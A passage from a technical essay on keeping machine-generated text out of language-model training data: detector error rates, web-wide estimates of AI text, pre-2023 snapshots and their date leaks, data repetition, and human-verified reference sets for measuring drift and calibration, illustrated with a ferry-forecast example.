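Using two detectors together reduces only one kind of error at a time. Open Pangram and Binoculars make almost unrelated mistakes on human text, so both flagged only 0.3% of the old pages that were wholly or partly in English. A developer who deletes a page only when both detectors flag it would therefore lose very little human text, but would keep more machine text. Deleting every page that either detector flags would remove more machine text but lose more human text. The gain in machine text removed is limited because the two detectors tend to miss the same machine texts. With the correlation the team measured,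 about 13% of the fully machine-written English text would escape both, compared with 8% if their misses were independent.

Detectors can run fast enough to filter web crawls. Open Pangram processed 30 pages a second, so one copy would need about 20 months to process the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl collection. Twenty copies could roughly keep up with the monthly crawls.

### How much machine text there is to find

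In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample, and 35% of the pages in that sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are probably not typical, since news sites and blogs have more reason to date their pages than shops do.

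Open Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages crawled in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Earlier models could have written a few of these pages, but nearly all are probably false positives, because a commercial version of Pangram found almost no machine text in the early crawls.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human pages does little harm where machine text is common. Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of .com pages in early 2026, so about one flagged page in ten was probably human. On .edu sites, it flagged about 0.5% of pages in 2021 and 2022 and 1.0% in early 2026. If the earlier flags were errors and the error rate hasn't changed, about half of the university pages a filter would now delete were written by people.

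Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, the share of newly published websites in mid-2025 that a model had written or helped to write. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive and examined the oldest saved copy of each. Pew Research Center treats the two results as broadly consistent, but the match is weaker confirmation than it appears because they measure different things. Dolezal and colleagues counted pages that were new in a given month, whereas the Pew figure covers everything dated since November 2022, including pages from 2023, when machine text was much rarer.

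Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f),

where f is the false positive rate and d is the share of machine text that the detector catches. Their full model estimates these rates separately for different kinds of page. They concluded that 24% of all pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited, including 33% of pages only in English and 17% of pages with no English. Since January 2025 the overall share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year.

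This is hard to reconcile with the Pew study's 10%, because both teams used Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. Correcting the Pew figure, with f at 1% and d at 72%, raises it only to about 13%. Some of the gap may come from the teams' different thresholds, and from Visokay and colleagues removing menus and excluding pages with under 500 characters of main text. For now, a developer can't be sure whether a tenth or a third of English pages are machine-written, and needs to know this share to use the noisy-label formula for watermarks.

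The teams agree more on where machine text appears. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages, and on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% from the most-linked. A developer can use these shares as priors and require more evidence before deleting a government page than a page from an obscure shop.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 new pages, and models wrote 350 of them. A detector that misses 10% of machine pages leaves 35 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human pages, about 644 of the 650 human pages remain. The filtered set then has about 679 pages, and about 5% of them are machine-written.

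The detector in this example is better than Open Pangram. The other rows below use the shares and false positive rates that Visokay and colleagues measured, and assume that Open Pangram catches 72% of machine text:

| 1,000 pages | Machine pages before | Machine pages left | Human pages deleted | Machine share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pages, example above | 350 | 35 | 7 | 5% |
| English only | 328 | 92 | 30 | 13% |
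| English and another language | 202 | 57 | 227 | 9% |

For the mixed-language pages, the filter deletes more human pages than machine ones.

Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the purpose. The most worrying figure comes from *Strong Model Collapse*, discussed earlier. Its theorem implies that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the field. To cut the machine share from 35% to 0.1%, a detector could miss only about one machine page in 540. But the theorem counts even a small lasting error as collapse, and 5% is quite good if the aim is to keep average error low. If all the remaining machine text came from the previous model, each round of training would pass on only a twentieth of that model's error.

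The greater danger to a posterior is that the 35 pages may all repeat one claim, as the unlabelled articles about the ferry's engine did. They would do much less harm if they covered 35 different subjects.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in false claims as machine text spread across the web. This is reassuring about accuracy, but a learner can still double-count true claims when machine text restates them. They also found that machine-written pages were more alike in content than human-written ones and scored twice as high for positive sentiment, so machine text that passes the filter will tend to make the training target more positive.

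### Human text that resembles machine text

The human pages that a filter deletes are not a random sample. Let p(x) be the probability that a human text is x, and s(x) the chance that x passes the detector. The human text that remains follows the distribution

p(x) × s(x) / (the sum of p × s over all texts).

If s(x) is 0.99 for every text, it cancels and the filter only makes the dataset slightly smaller. But suppose the harbour office announces delays in stock phrases that resemble a chatbot's, so genuine reports of a late ferry pass the filter 90% of the time, while genuine reports of an on-time ferry pass 99% of the time. If 44% of all reports say "late", only 42% of those that pass do. Under a strictly proper score, the model then does best in expectation by reporting 42%. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because they go through the same filter.

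Open Pangram's error rates imply a larger shift. Among human pages that are wholly or partly in English, the share of mixed-language pages falls from about 45% to 38% after filtering. The next model would learn less from bilingual communities, even though the filter has no rule about language.

A developer who knows s(x) can undo the shift by giving each remaining text a weight of 1/s(x). In the ferry example, every surviving "late" report would count as 1.11 reports and every "on time" report as 1.01, which restores 44%. The developer can use pages from before 2022 to estimate s for each language, length and type of site. Weights based on these estimates correct the balance between categories, but within a category the texts most like a chatbot's would still be too rare. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of text that never passes the filter.

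Old pages may also become less representative of new human writing. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent web pages as in 2023, and that words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency. Much of the increase must come from machine text, but if people are picking up the same habits, false positives will become more common than the old pages suggest.

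The machine text that a detector misses is also a biased sample, because it is the part that the detector scores as most human. A model that trains on it in every round could gradually learn to produce text that the detector misses.

### Experiments with filtered training data

Drayson and colleagues tested whether a detector can prevent model collapse. They repeatedly trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on an unlabeled mixture of Wikipedia text and machine-written continuations. Their detector gave each text a probability q of being machine-written. They then drew a new training set at random, with each text's chance of selection proportional to (1 − q)ᵇ, rather than deleting texts above a threshold. Raising the exponent b, which is at least 1, strengthens the preference for human-looking text. The new set was one and a half times as large as the original, and the same text could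 appear in it up to ten times.

Over nine generations, models that trained on the whole mixture got worse, while those that trained on the resampled text did not. Final perplexity was 26% lower with resampling in the best case and 1% to 7% lower in the others. When the mixture contained equal amounts of human and machine text, resampling gave better results than training on the human text alone.

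This is good evidence that an imperfect detector can protect average performance, at least for small models whose text is fairly easy to recognize. It is weaker evidence that one can protect a posterior, because a learner may count one log entry as ten crossings. Resampling also shifts the target further than deletion, because it gives more weight to the least machine-like texts even among those that would pass a threshold.

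*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) filters text for variety without trying to identify who wrote it. For each word in a document, a program finds the shortest sequence starting there that hasn't occurred earlier in the document. Long sequences indicate repetition. In each of six generations, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 80 documents and then trained on the 40 least repetitive. The last generation's documents contained 42% more distinct three-word phrases than those of a model that had trained on random selections.

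Selecting the documents the model had been least certain about did not significantly improve variety. After one round of training, the model was almost equally certain about all its documents, so ranking them by certainty was close to random. With either filter, the models' scores on a common-sense test still fell from 73% to about 65%.

All the training text in this experiment was machine-written, so the filter could preserve variety but couldn't add evidence about the world. On a corpus that mixes human and machine text, it could do harm by removing accurate but repetitive records. For example, a variety filter would discard a harbour log that reads "late, on time, late" for years before it discarded a chatbot's inventive essay about the ferry.

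### The case for not filtering

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, challenge the idea of cleaning web text. They compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half the text, and the strictest, a widely used recipe called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped.

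Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Larger samples required more computation before this happened. Extrapolating to a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the team estimated that unfiltered text would beat text from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times its figure for the largest training runs.

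They also deliberately added junk. Random strings of letters did large models little harm, and documents with their words shuffled often helped, since related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. They argue that this is because a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, which they prove for a simple linear model when the inputs for different tasks are distinct enough to separate. Text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France, should still do damage. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, pages supporting the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

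These results don't settle whether to filter machine text, because the team's pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains very little of it. Mohri and colleagues call the effect of AI-generated content unclear. Their explanation also gives some reason to doubt that filtering helps. A large model may learn to recognize the machine text that a detector would catch, and so keep it from affecting its predictions about what people write. Text fluent enough to pass a good detector will probably also look human to the model, but a filter wouldn't remove that text anyway.

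Their main argument against filtering, that it throws away useful text, is much weaker here because their strictest filter removed 98% of the text, whereas an accurate detector would remove about 1% of the human pages and most of the machine ones. They measured success by average log loss on held-out text, which wouldn't show whether a model had become overconfident in a claim after training on 30 copies of it. One of their three test sets was machine-written, although the results were similar on the other two.

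A direct test would repeat the experiment with pages from 2026, training some models on all the pages and others only on those a detector passes. The researchers would have to compare the models on text known to be human-written, and check the models' confidence as well as their average penalty.

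## Training only on text collected before 2023

A developer can train only on a snapshot, a collection of text fixed before a stated date, instead of judging each page by its wording. The ferry chatbot cannot have written any page that a crawler saved before the chatbot first ran. The date cutoff works even for paraphrases, short posts and text that has lost its labels, which cause problems for logs, watermarks and detectors.

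### What a date proves

Bengio and colleagues rely on the same ordering in their Scientist AI design, where they assume that a Predictor's deployed answers did not cause any of its own training records. In practice, they also rule out causes dated later than their effects.

The assumption about deployed answers covers only a single Predictor, so D_n may still contain text written by its predecessors. A snapshot taken before the first model in the line excludes that text too. If the developer trains every later model on that snapshot, they all have the same target, no matter how much of the earlier models' text has been published.

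The right cutoff depends on the developer. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a snapshot from 2022 can contain text by ChatGPT's predecessors and, if taken in December, by ChatGPT. If a developer starts a new line of models today, even this year's web contains none of their outputs, but it contains a lot of text by other models, which may share the new model's sources and errors. The end of 2022 is a compromise that excludes nearly all chatbot text, whichever company's model wrote it.

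### Which date counts

The cutoff should apply to the date someone saved the text, because a stated publication date can be wrong and a page can change after publication. Researchers who train models only on historical text have repeatedly run into wrong dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913, mostly from scanned library books. The model still gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library's records dated some serials by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later got into the training data.

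*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. The model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although the team had filtered the text for anachronisms. They mention that later facts can get in through faulty dates and through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

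A web page dated 2019 but first crawled in 2026 may also contain a chatbot-written paragraph added in between. Only a copy saved in 2019 can rule this out.

Processing the text after collection can also break the guarantee. Levine and colleagues found that text-recognition systems built on vision-language models read old scans more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts, so they used conventional software for talkie, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). They later used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

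A developer who has a language model contextualize a pre-2023 snapshot takes the same risk. Even a quality filter can carry later information. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on successive months of web text and left out one standard filter because its makers had trained it on data from all months.

To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia and measured how surprising a description of each was to a model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising to the model, while a modern Llama model showed no such increase. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, stresses the need for this kind of comparison, since later text may be harder for any model to predict.

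Direct questions are harder to interpret. One version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of events after 1913, but only 6.2% of earlier ones, so it may have learned later facts that it couldn't recall. *Test of Time* (2025) also found that models did worse on research papers from after their cutoff when filling in missing words, but not when answering questions that a language model had written from the same papers. Scores that stay steady past the cutoff are therefore weak evidence that later text leaked into the training data.

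### Machine text from before 2023

Text collected before 2023 can't come from a model built later, but people didn't necessarily write all of it. Long before ChatGPT, websites published automatic translations, spam pages and weather reports generated from templates, and bots posted on forums and social networks. Some businesses were already using GPT-3 to write marketing copy.

It is unclear how much AI-generated text a pre-2023 snapshot contains. Mohri and colleagues expect only a small amount in their pool, but they didn't measure it. Pangram flagged very little text in early crawls, which is encouraging, but detectors may miss the kind of machine text that existed then. An earlier version of Pangram missed text from two old OpenAI models.

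Old machine text does have one advantage, which is that its errors can't build up. In the earlier mixture formula, the machine-written share came from q_t, the latest model. In a snapshot it comes from a fixed source m, so the target is

a·p + (1 − a)·m

in every round. If one report in fifty comes from a bot that never mentions headaches, a true headache rate of 15% looks like 14.7%, in the first round and in the hundredth.

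A pre-2023 snapshot can still lead to double counting. If a website translated one harbour notice into ten languages in 2015, a learner may treat the translations as ten separate reports of the same delay, just as it would if ten newspapers had copied the notice by hand. A developer who uses a snapshot still has to remove duplicates and record sources.

### How much old text there is

Mohri and colleagues sampled DCLM-Pool, which contains all of Common Crawl from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. Heavy filtering reduces it to about 3.8 trillion. A looser recipe, RefinedWeb, kept 13% of their sample. At that rate, the whole pool would yield about 31 trillion tokens, including duplicates. If large models can do without filtering, as the team's experiments suggest, some of the discarded text is usable too.

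These amounts no longer far exceed what training requires. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese article about AI companies buying old books, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed 14.8 trillion tokens to train its V3 model. Mohri and colleagues use the newer DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, even a model with 50 billion parameters needs 30 trillion tokens.

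Stopping at 2022 causes little of this shortage. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. At 3% a year, the web of late 2022 held about 89% as much text as today's, and some of the text added since is machine-written. Developers who use the whole web will therefore run short of text almost as soon as those who stop at 2022.

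### Repeating the same text

When text is scarce, developers usually train on the same text several times. This is different from putting copies into the dataset. If the dataset contained the harbour log's three entries twice, the posterior would be based on six crossings. A second training pass leaves the number at three and can bring the model closer to the same target.

A flexible network that trains for too long on those three entries will overfit and output 67%, the frequency of lateness in the log, instead of the posterior probability of 44%. Ordinary next-word training rewards this, but an objective whose only optimum is P_n would not.

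According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), an influential 2023 study found that training for about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as using fresh text, and that gains from further passes remained useful until about 16 and ended at around 40. The study's formula counts each additional pass as less fresh text than the one before. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that this limits the total gain from repetition, however many passes are made.

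The ceiling turns out to be too optimistic, because extra passes can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with fresh text directly. Let U be the number of unique tokens, D the total number of training tokens including repeats, and U_eq the number of fresh tokens that would give the same result. The average value of a repeated token is then

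η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

If four passes over one billion tokens work as well as three billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth two thirds of a fresh one. In the main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after four to ten passes, depending on how much training each parameter received. Of the repeated runs that could be compared, about a quarter did worse than a single pass over the same text.

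In a separate experiment with one billion unique tokens, a repeated token in four-pass training was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for the smallest model and 0.59 for a model with a billion parameters. If those values held for the 3.8 trillion tokens left after heavy filtering, four passes would be worth 10 to 13 trillion fresh tokens, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. That estimate extrapolates very far, from one billion unique tokens to 3.8 trillion. For a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at two billion.

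Chai and Xiong found that repeating one chunk of text before moving on to the next was much worse than going through the whole collection on each pass. Predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated.

Developers with plenty of computing power can get more out of scarce text. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the usual recipe overfitted as they added passes over the text or parameters. They then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its normal strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes matched the best result of the usual recipe with an estimated 5.17 times less data.

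Averaging models is a promising way to approximate a posterior, since the traveller also averages the predictions of two theories. But several networks trained on one dataset only roughly represent all the theories that fit it. The team also measured prediction error rather than agreement with a posterior.

Running many models takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate eight of them, which kept 83% of the benefit of running all eight. The eight models' outputs help the small model compute the target but add no observations. The same is true of the simulated examples that train the Scientist AI inference machine.

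It is unclear whether these methods work on trillions of tokens. The largest collection in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) had three billion. The paper also reports that the best results can require an impractically long sequence of training steps, which extra processors can't shorten.

### Books and archives

A developer can also add to its supply of pre-2023 text with material that never reached the web. Printed books are especially suitable because nobody can edit a copy after it is printed. TMTPost, citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that AI companies buy used books through a broker in orders of 1,000 to a million. The broker advertises books printed before 2022 as free of machine-generated text. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in one year on millions of printed books, which it cut up, scanned and destroyed.

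In June 2025, a US federal judge held that this scanning was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies infringed copyright. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Publishers can also license their books, and one publishing executive said current offers were about $10 per book for permanent training rights.

Books would add quality more than volume. At roughly 100,000 tokens each, two million books contain 200 billion tokens, or about 5% of the heavily filtered web pool. Adding a trillion tokens would take ten million books, which would cost $100 million to license at $10 each.

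Older archives are cheaper because their copyright has expired. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Smaller languages have much less. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

Scanning errors reduce the value of such text. In one comparison, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better recognition software would help, but a developer has to make sure it can't add modern facts.

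### What a snapshot leaves out

If one fact in ten changes each year, about a third of what was true at the end of 2022 is out of date four years later. A posterior can account for this if the records it is based on are dated, as contextualized records are. Suppose the harbour log's three entries are from 2022, and each year there is a 10% chance that the operator replaces the ferry with one the traveller knows nothing about. After four years, the probability that the current ferry is unreliable falls from 80% to 69%. The chance of a delay tomorrow falls from 44% to 41%, closer to the 35% the traveller would have given before seeing the log.

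Training only on old data therefore makes a good posterior less certain. For a predictor meant to report a posterior, this is a much smaller problem than the overconfidence caused by miscounting machine-generated text. Users will still be disappointed if the predictor can't identify the winner of a 2024 election.

Bengio and colleagues assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so old data can inform forecasts. The assumption is reasonable for engines and tides, but old data doesn't show which ferry the operator is running now.

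Li and colleagues measured how performance changes with time. They built a benchmark from 114 Common Crawl collections between May 2013 and July 2024 and trained a new model with three billion parameters about every two years, on all the text available by then. They compared each one with the final model, trained on text up to July 2024. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was than the final model's. The first column covers text from the time when each model was the newest, and the second covers later text, often from several years later:

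| Test text | Text from its time | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 4% | 18% |
| News | 2% | 11% |
| Wikipedia pages | 2% | 7% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 6% | 16% |
| PyTorch documentation | 6% | 22% |
| NumPy documentation | 1% | 2% |
| Mathematics questions | 3% lower | 2% lower |

PyTorch is a newer software library than NumPy and changes faster. The older models were slightly better at mathematics, apparently because the crawls from before 2016 contained the most useful mathematical text. The older models trained on less text, which explains part of the gap in the other rows. A model trained only on pre-2023 text would therefore be slightly worse as a mathematical assistant but much worse for a programmer using a new library.

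Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained a model with four billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58% on seven common-sense tests, while Google's similarly sized Gemma 3, which had no date limit, averaged 69%. Kelly and colleagues attribute most such gaps to differences in scale. This is plausible, but their 2024 version had trained on text up to that December, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much worse a model would perform if its training text ended years earlier.

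### Models with no modern text

Models trained only on historical text are a more extreme test. Levine and colleagues compared one such model, talkie, with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages using the same amount of computation. Talkie performed similarly on basic language and number tasks but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

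Talkie can write very simple Python programs after seeing examples in its prompt, although digital computers didn't exist when its training text was written. In one case, it wrote a decoding program for a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign. Its correct programs are all one line long or small changes to the examples. Models trained on the web do far better.

Changes in language also affect scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, with settings such as baking biscuits at a hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Four years of change in vocabulary and style should matter far less, but it probably causes some of the losses on time-based benchmarks.

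Results from these models suggest that general abilities depend less on recent text than factual knowledge does. They also show that it is hard to get a clean early cutoff from an existing model. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably keep it from using information from after that date.

### Adding recent information

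A developer can leave the trained model unchanged and have a program look up current pages when a user asks a question. In a Predictor, these pages become part of the query, and the answer is P_n conditioned on them. A search about tomorrow's ferry could find this morning's harbour notice, but also the chatbot's two invented posts. An error from those posts would affect that one answer, not the training target. The program still has to record where each page came from.

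A model trained only on text collected before 2023 may be particularly easy to mislead when chatbots restate one claim on ten websites. Its training data contain almost no such cases, so it will probably treat the ten matching pages as more independent than they are.

Dated measurements are safer to add than newer text because tide gauges, ship-tracking systems and automated software tests produce records that don't depend on what anyone writes. A developer could add a ship tracker's arrival times for 2026 to update the model's probabilities about the ferry without adding a sentence that a chatbot might have written. The developer should get the figures from whoever runs the instrument, since a table on a website may be made up. Measurements cover only a small part of what people ask about, and they can still reflect a model's influence on events, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast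 and jam the road it recommends.

For everything else, the developer needs new text. Li and colleagues tested a way to add it, spending half of each monthly update on that month's pages and half on pages from earlier months. With a suitable training schedule, this roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years on general web text, using 62% less computation. Training only on the new pages made models forget older ones. About a quarter of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained machine text, so if a developer used this half-and-half mix without filtering, about 12% of the pages in each update would contain it.

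Many pages in a new crawl are old pages with small edits. Removing every page that resembles the snapshot would avoid counting them again, but Li and colleagues warn that it can also discard pages where only a few important facts have changed. For example, it could discard an updated ferry timetable when the developer wants the changes. It would be better to compare the two versions and add only the differences, with the date of the new copy.

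The developer can reduce the risk further by choosing sources with little machine text. On .gov sites, 5.8% of pages were affected. Adding a trillion tokens from such sites to 3.8 trillion tokens of old web text would bring the share in the whole collection to about 1.2%, if tokens follow the same pattern as pages. That average is misleading for recent events, though. If a second ferry entered service in 2025, everything the model learns about it comes from the new pages, so clean text from 2015 can't offset their errors.

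## Human reference sets kept out of training

Logs, watermarks, detectors and date cutoffs all miss some machine text, and a developer can't tell from the training data alone how much harm that text does. To find out, the developer can score every new model on a reference set, a collection of verified human text and labels that no model trains on.

In the ferry example, the reference set could be a notebook in which someone on the quay records every arrival, and which nobody shows to the chatbot. If 40 of the 100 crossings in the notebook were late and the model's forecast has risen from 44% to 49%, the forecast is moving away from the observed rate. Measuring this doesn't change the training target, which improves only if the developer acts on the result, for example by finding and removing the invented entries in the harbour log.

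### Building the set

Drift is measured against a reference set, so the developer has to decide which human text the model should match. A random sample of web pages represents the web, including its spam. Sampling at random within each language, subject and kind of site gives enough documents to measure drift in the small groups too. Hand-picking well-written articles would probably understate the drift, because polished prose is the human writing chatbots imitate best.

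Rare cases require extra documents. A random sample of 10,000 reports about a medicine would contain only about ten mentions of a side effect that one person in a thousand suffers. The developer can collect several hundred more reports that mention it and give them less weight in the overall average.

Text from before 2023 is easy to get and mostly written by people, but it is out of date, and models have probably trained on it already. The developer would have to remove every copy and close paraphrase from the training data, or a model could score well by recalling it. New text avoids both problems, but the developer has to prove that a person wrote it. A detector can't prove this, and it would reject the human texts that most resemble a chatbot's, which would make any model look further from human writing than it is.

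The set also has to stay secret. The developer should score models on its own machines, because pasting the documents into a rival's chatbot could put them in the rival's next training set. A unique random string in each file makes leaks easier to find.

Language and events change, so a reference set needs new documents every year or so. For one round of evaluation, the developer should score the same models on both the old and new documents, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the documents for a change in the model. The developer should remove documents that have leaked or have influenced many decisions. It can then train on them, because they are still verified human text.

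### Paid writers who use chatbots

People paid to write new text may now use a language model to do it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. In July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found a rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Rates may have been lower for other tasks, because summarizing is easy to hand to a chatbot.

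More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey about drones and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, out of about 50 people on each. Nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

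The flagged answers would have made a poor reference set. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others. The flagged participants' answers to a question about data privacy were also more alike than the others' answers.

Countermeasures against AI use had limited success. On Prolific, the researchers asked 50 participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but they flagged only four of the 50 who were not asked, so the difference may be due to chance. After they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, about 29% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% had no keystroke data, which suggests that those participants had disabled the recording.

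Machine text also gets into datasets that researchers publish as human. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from online workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers from language models. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but 14% had kept some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

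Xu and Malkin saw no participants using AI agents that operate a browser on their own. Such agents have improved since 2025, and one that types its answers letter by letter could make keystroke records much less useful. Supervising writers in a room without other devices gives stronger evidence that a person wrote the text. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, 10,000 documents that take an hour each would cost $150,000 plus the cost of supervision, which a large developer can afford. For labels, a ship tracker or another instrument is often cheaper and more reliable than a person.

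### Measuring drift

The developer calculates a model's average logarithmic penalty per token on each document, then averages over the documents. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the penalty varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token. With 10,000 documents, the standard error of the average is

0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005.

A rise of 0.01, equivalent to a 1% rise in perplexity, is two standard errors and therefore just visible.

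This assumes that the developer knows the old model's average exactly. If the old model's score comes from a different 10,000 documents, both averages are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is 0.007 and a rise of 0.01 could easily be chance. Scoring both models on the same documents removes most of the noise, because a document that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the difference between the models varies by only 0.05 nats from document to document, the standard error falls to 0.0005. Even 100 documents would give a standard error of 0.005.

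If the models split text into different tokens, the developer should compare penalties per character instead.

A few machine-written documents in the reference set can hide the drift. Suppose a new model's loss is 0.01 nats worse on human text but 0.1 nats better on chatbot text, because it trained on more chatbot text. If chatbots wrote 8% of the reference documents, the measured loss rises by only 0.92 × 0.01 − 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.0012 nats.

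Improvements in the model can also hide drift. New models are usually larger and train for longer, and a gain of 0.05 from these changes would hide a loss of 0.01 from contaminated data. To separate the two effects, the developer can train two small models in the same way, one with the suspect pages and one without, and compare them on the reference set.

### Overconfidence and lost rare cases

A model can become far too sure of particular claims while its average loss over all tokens barely changes. In the headache example, the clean posterior gave a claim a probability of 85% and the contaminated one gave it 99.9%. If such claims are true 85% of the time, the extra confidence raises the loss by an average of 0.61 nats per claim. If only one token in a thousand depends on such a claim, the average over all tokens rises by about 0.0006 nats, which is hard to detect even when both models score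 the same documents.

The developer should therefore test calibration separately, using claims already known to be true or false. The developer groups the claims by the probability the model gives them and counts how many in each group are true. Of 1,000 claims at 99.9%, about one should be false, so 150 false ones would clearly show overconfidence. The claims should cover many subjects, because 1,000 claims about one medicine might all be wrong for the same reason.

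A model can also lose rare cases with little effect on its average penalty. If it lowers the probability of the one-in-a-thousand side effect to one in ten thousand, its average penalty per report rises by only 0.0014 nats. But its penalty on the reports that mention the side effect rises by 2.3 nats, and the few hundred extra reports make this obvious. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* also treats falling variety in a model's output as a warning sign. The developer can check for this by comparing samples from the model with the reference documents.

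### Choosing models by their reference scores

A reference set becomes less reliable as developers base decisions on it. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good candidates and keeps the one with the best score on 100 documents about rare cases. If each candidate's score has its own random error of 0.005 nats, the winner will look about 0.0125 nats better than it is, which would hide a drift of 0.01. With 10,000 documents, the overestimate shrinks to about 0.001, so the small sets of rare cases become unreliable first.

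When developers use scores on a reference set to choose filters, training schedules and saved versions of a model, the set becomes part of training, because the final model depends on it. The effect is slight at first, since picking one candidate out of 100 conveys at most about 6.6 bits of information, but after enough choices the set is no longer an independent check. Developers can slow this down by using one set for everyday decisions and another only once per training round.

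Choosing candidates by reference score is compatible with consequence invariance as long as the documents are fixed before anyone deploys the candidates, because then nothing the candidates cause can change their scores.

Choosing between versions of a model by their errors after deployment is much more dangerous. Suppose two versions make forecasts for two similar ferries. One gives a 44% chance of a delay, 44% of crossings are late, and its average penalty is 0.686 nats. The other gives a 90% chance. Passengers read this forecast and turn up late, the crew waits for them, and 90% of crossings are late. Its average penalty is 0.325 nats, so a developer who keeps the more accurate version keeps the one whose forecasts caused the delays. Bengio and colleagues exclude this by requiring consequence invariance.

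Renewing the reference set can reintroduce the effects of a model's outputs in the same way, because people may write the new documents after reading the model's answers. The developer can still use these documents to measure drift, but it should choose between model versions using only documents it collected before deploying any of those versions.

### How much human data an anchor needs

If the measurements show drift, one response is to add human-written data to the training set in every round to pull the model back towards what people write. This data can't come from the current reference set, because the model would then be training on the documents used to test it.

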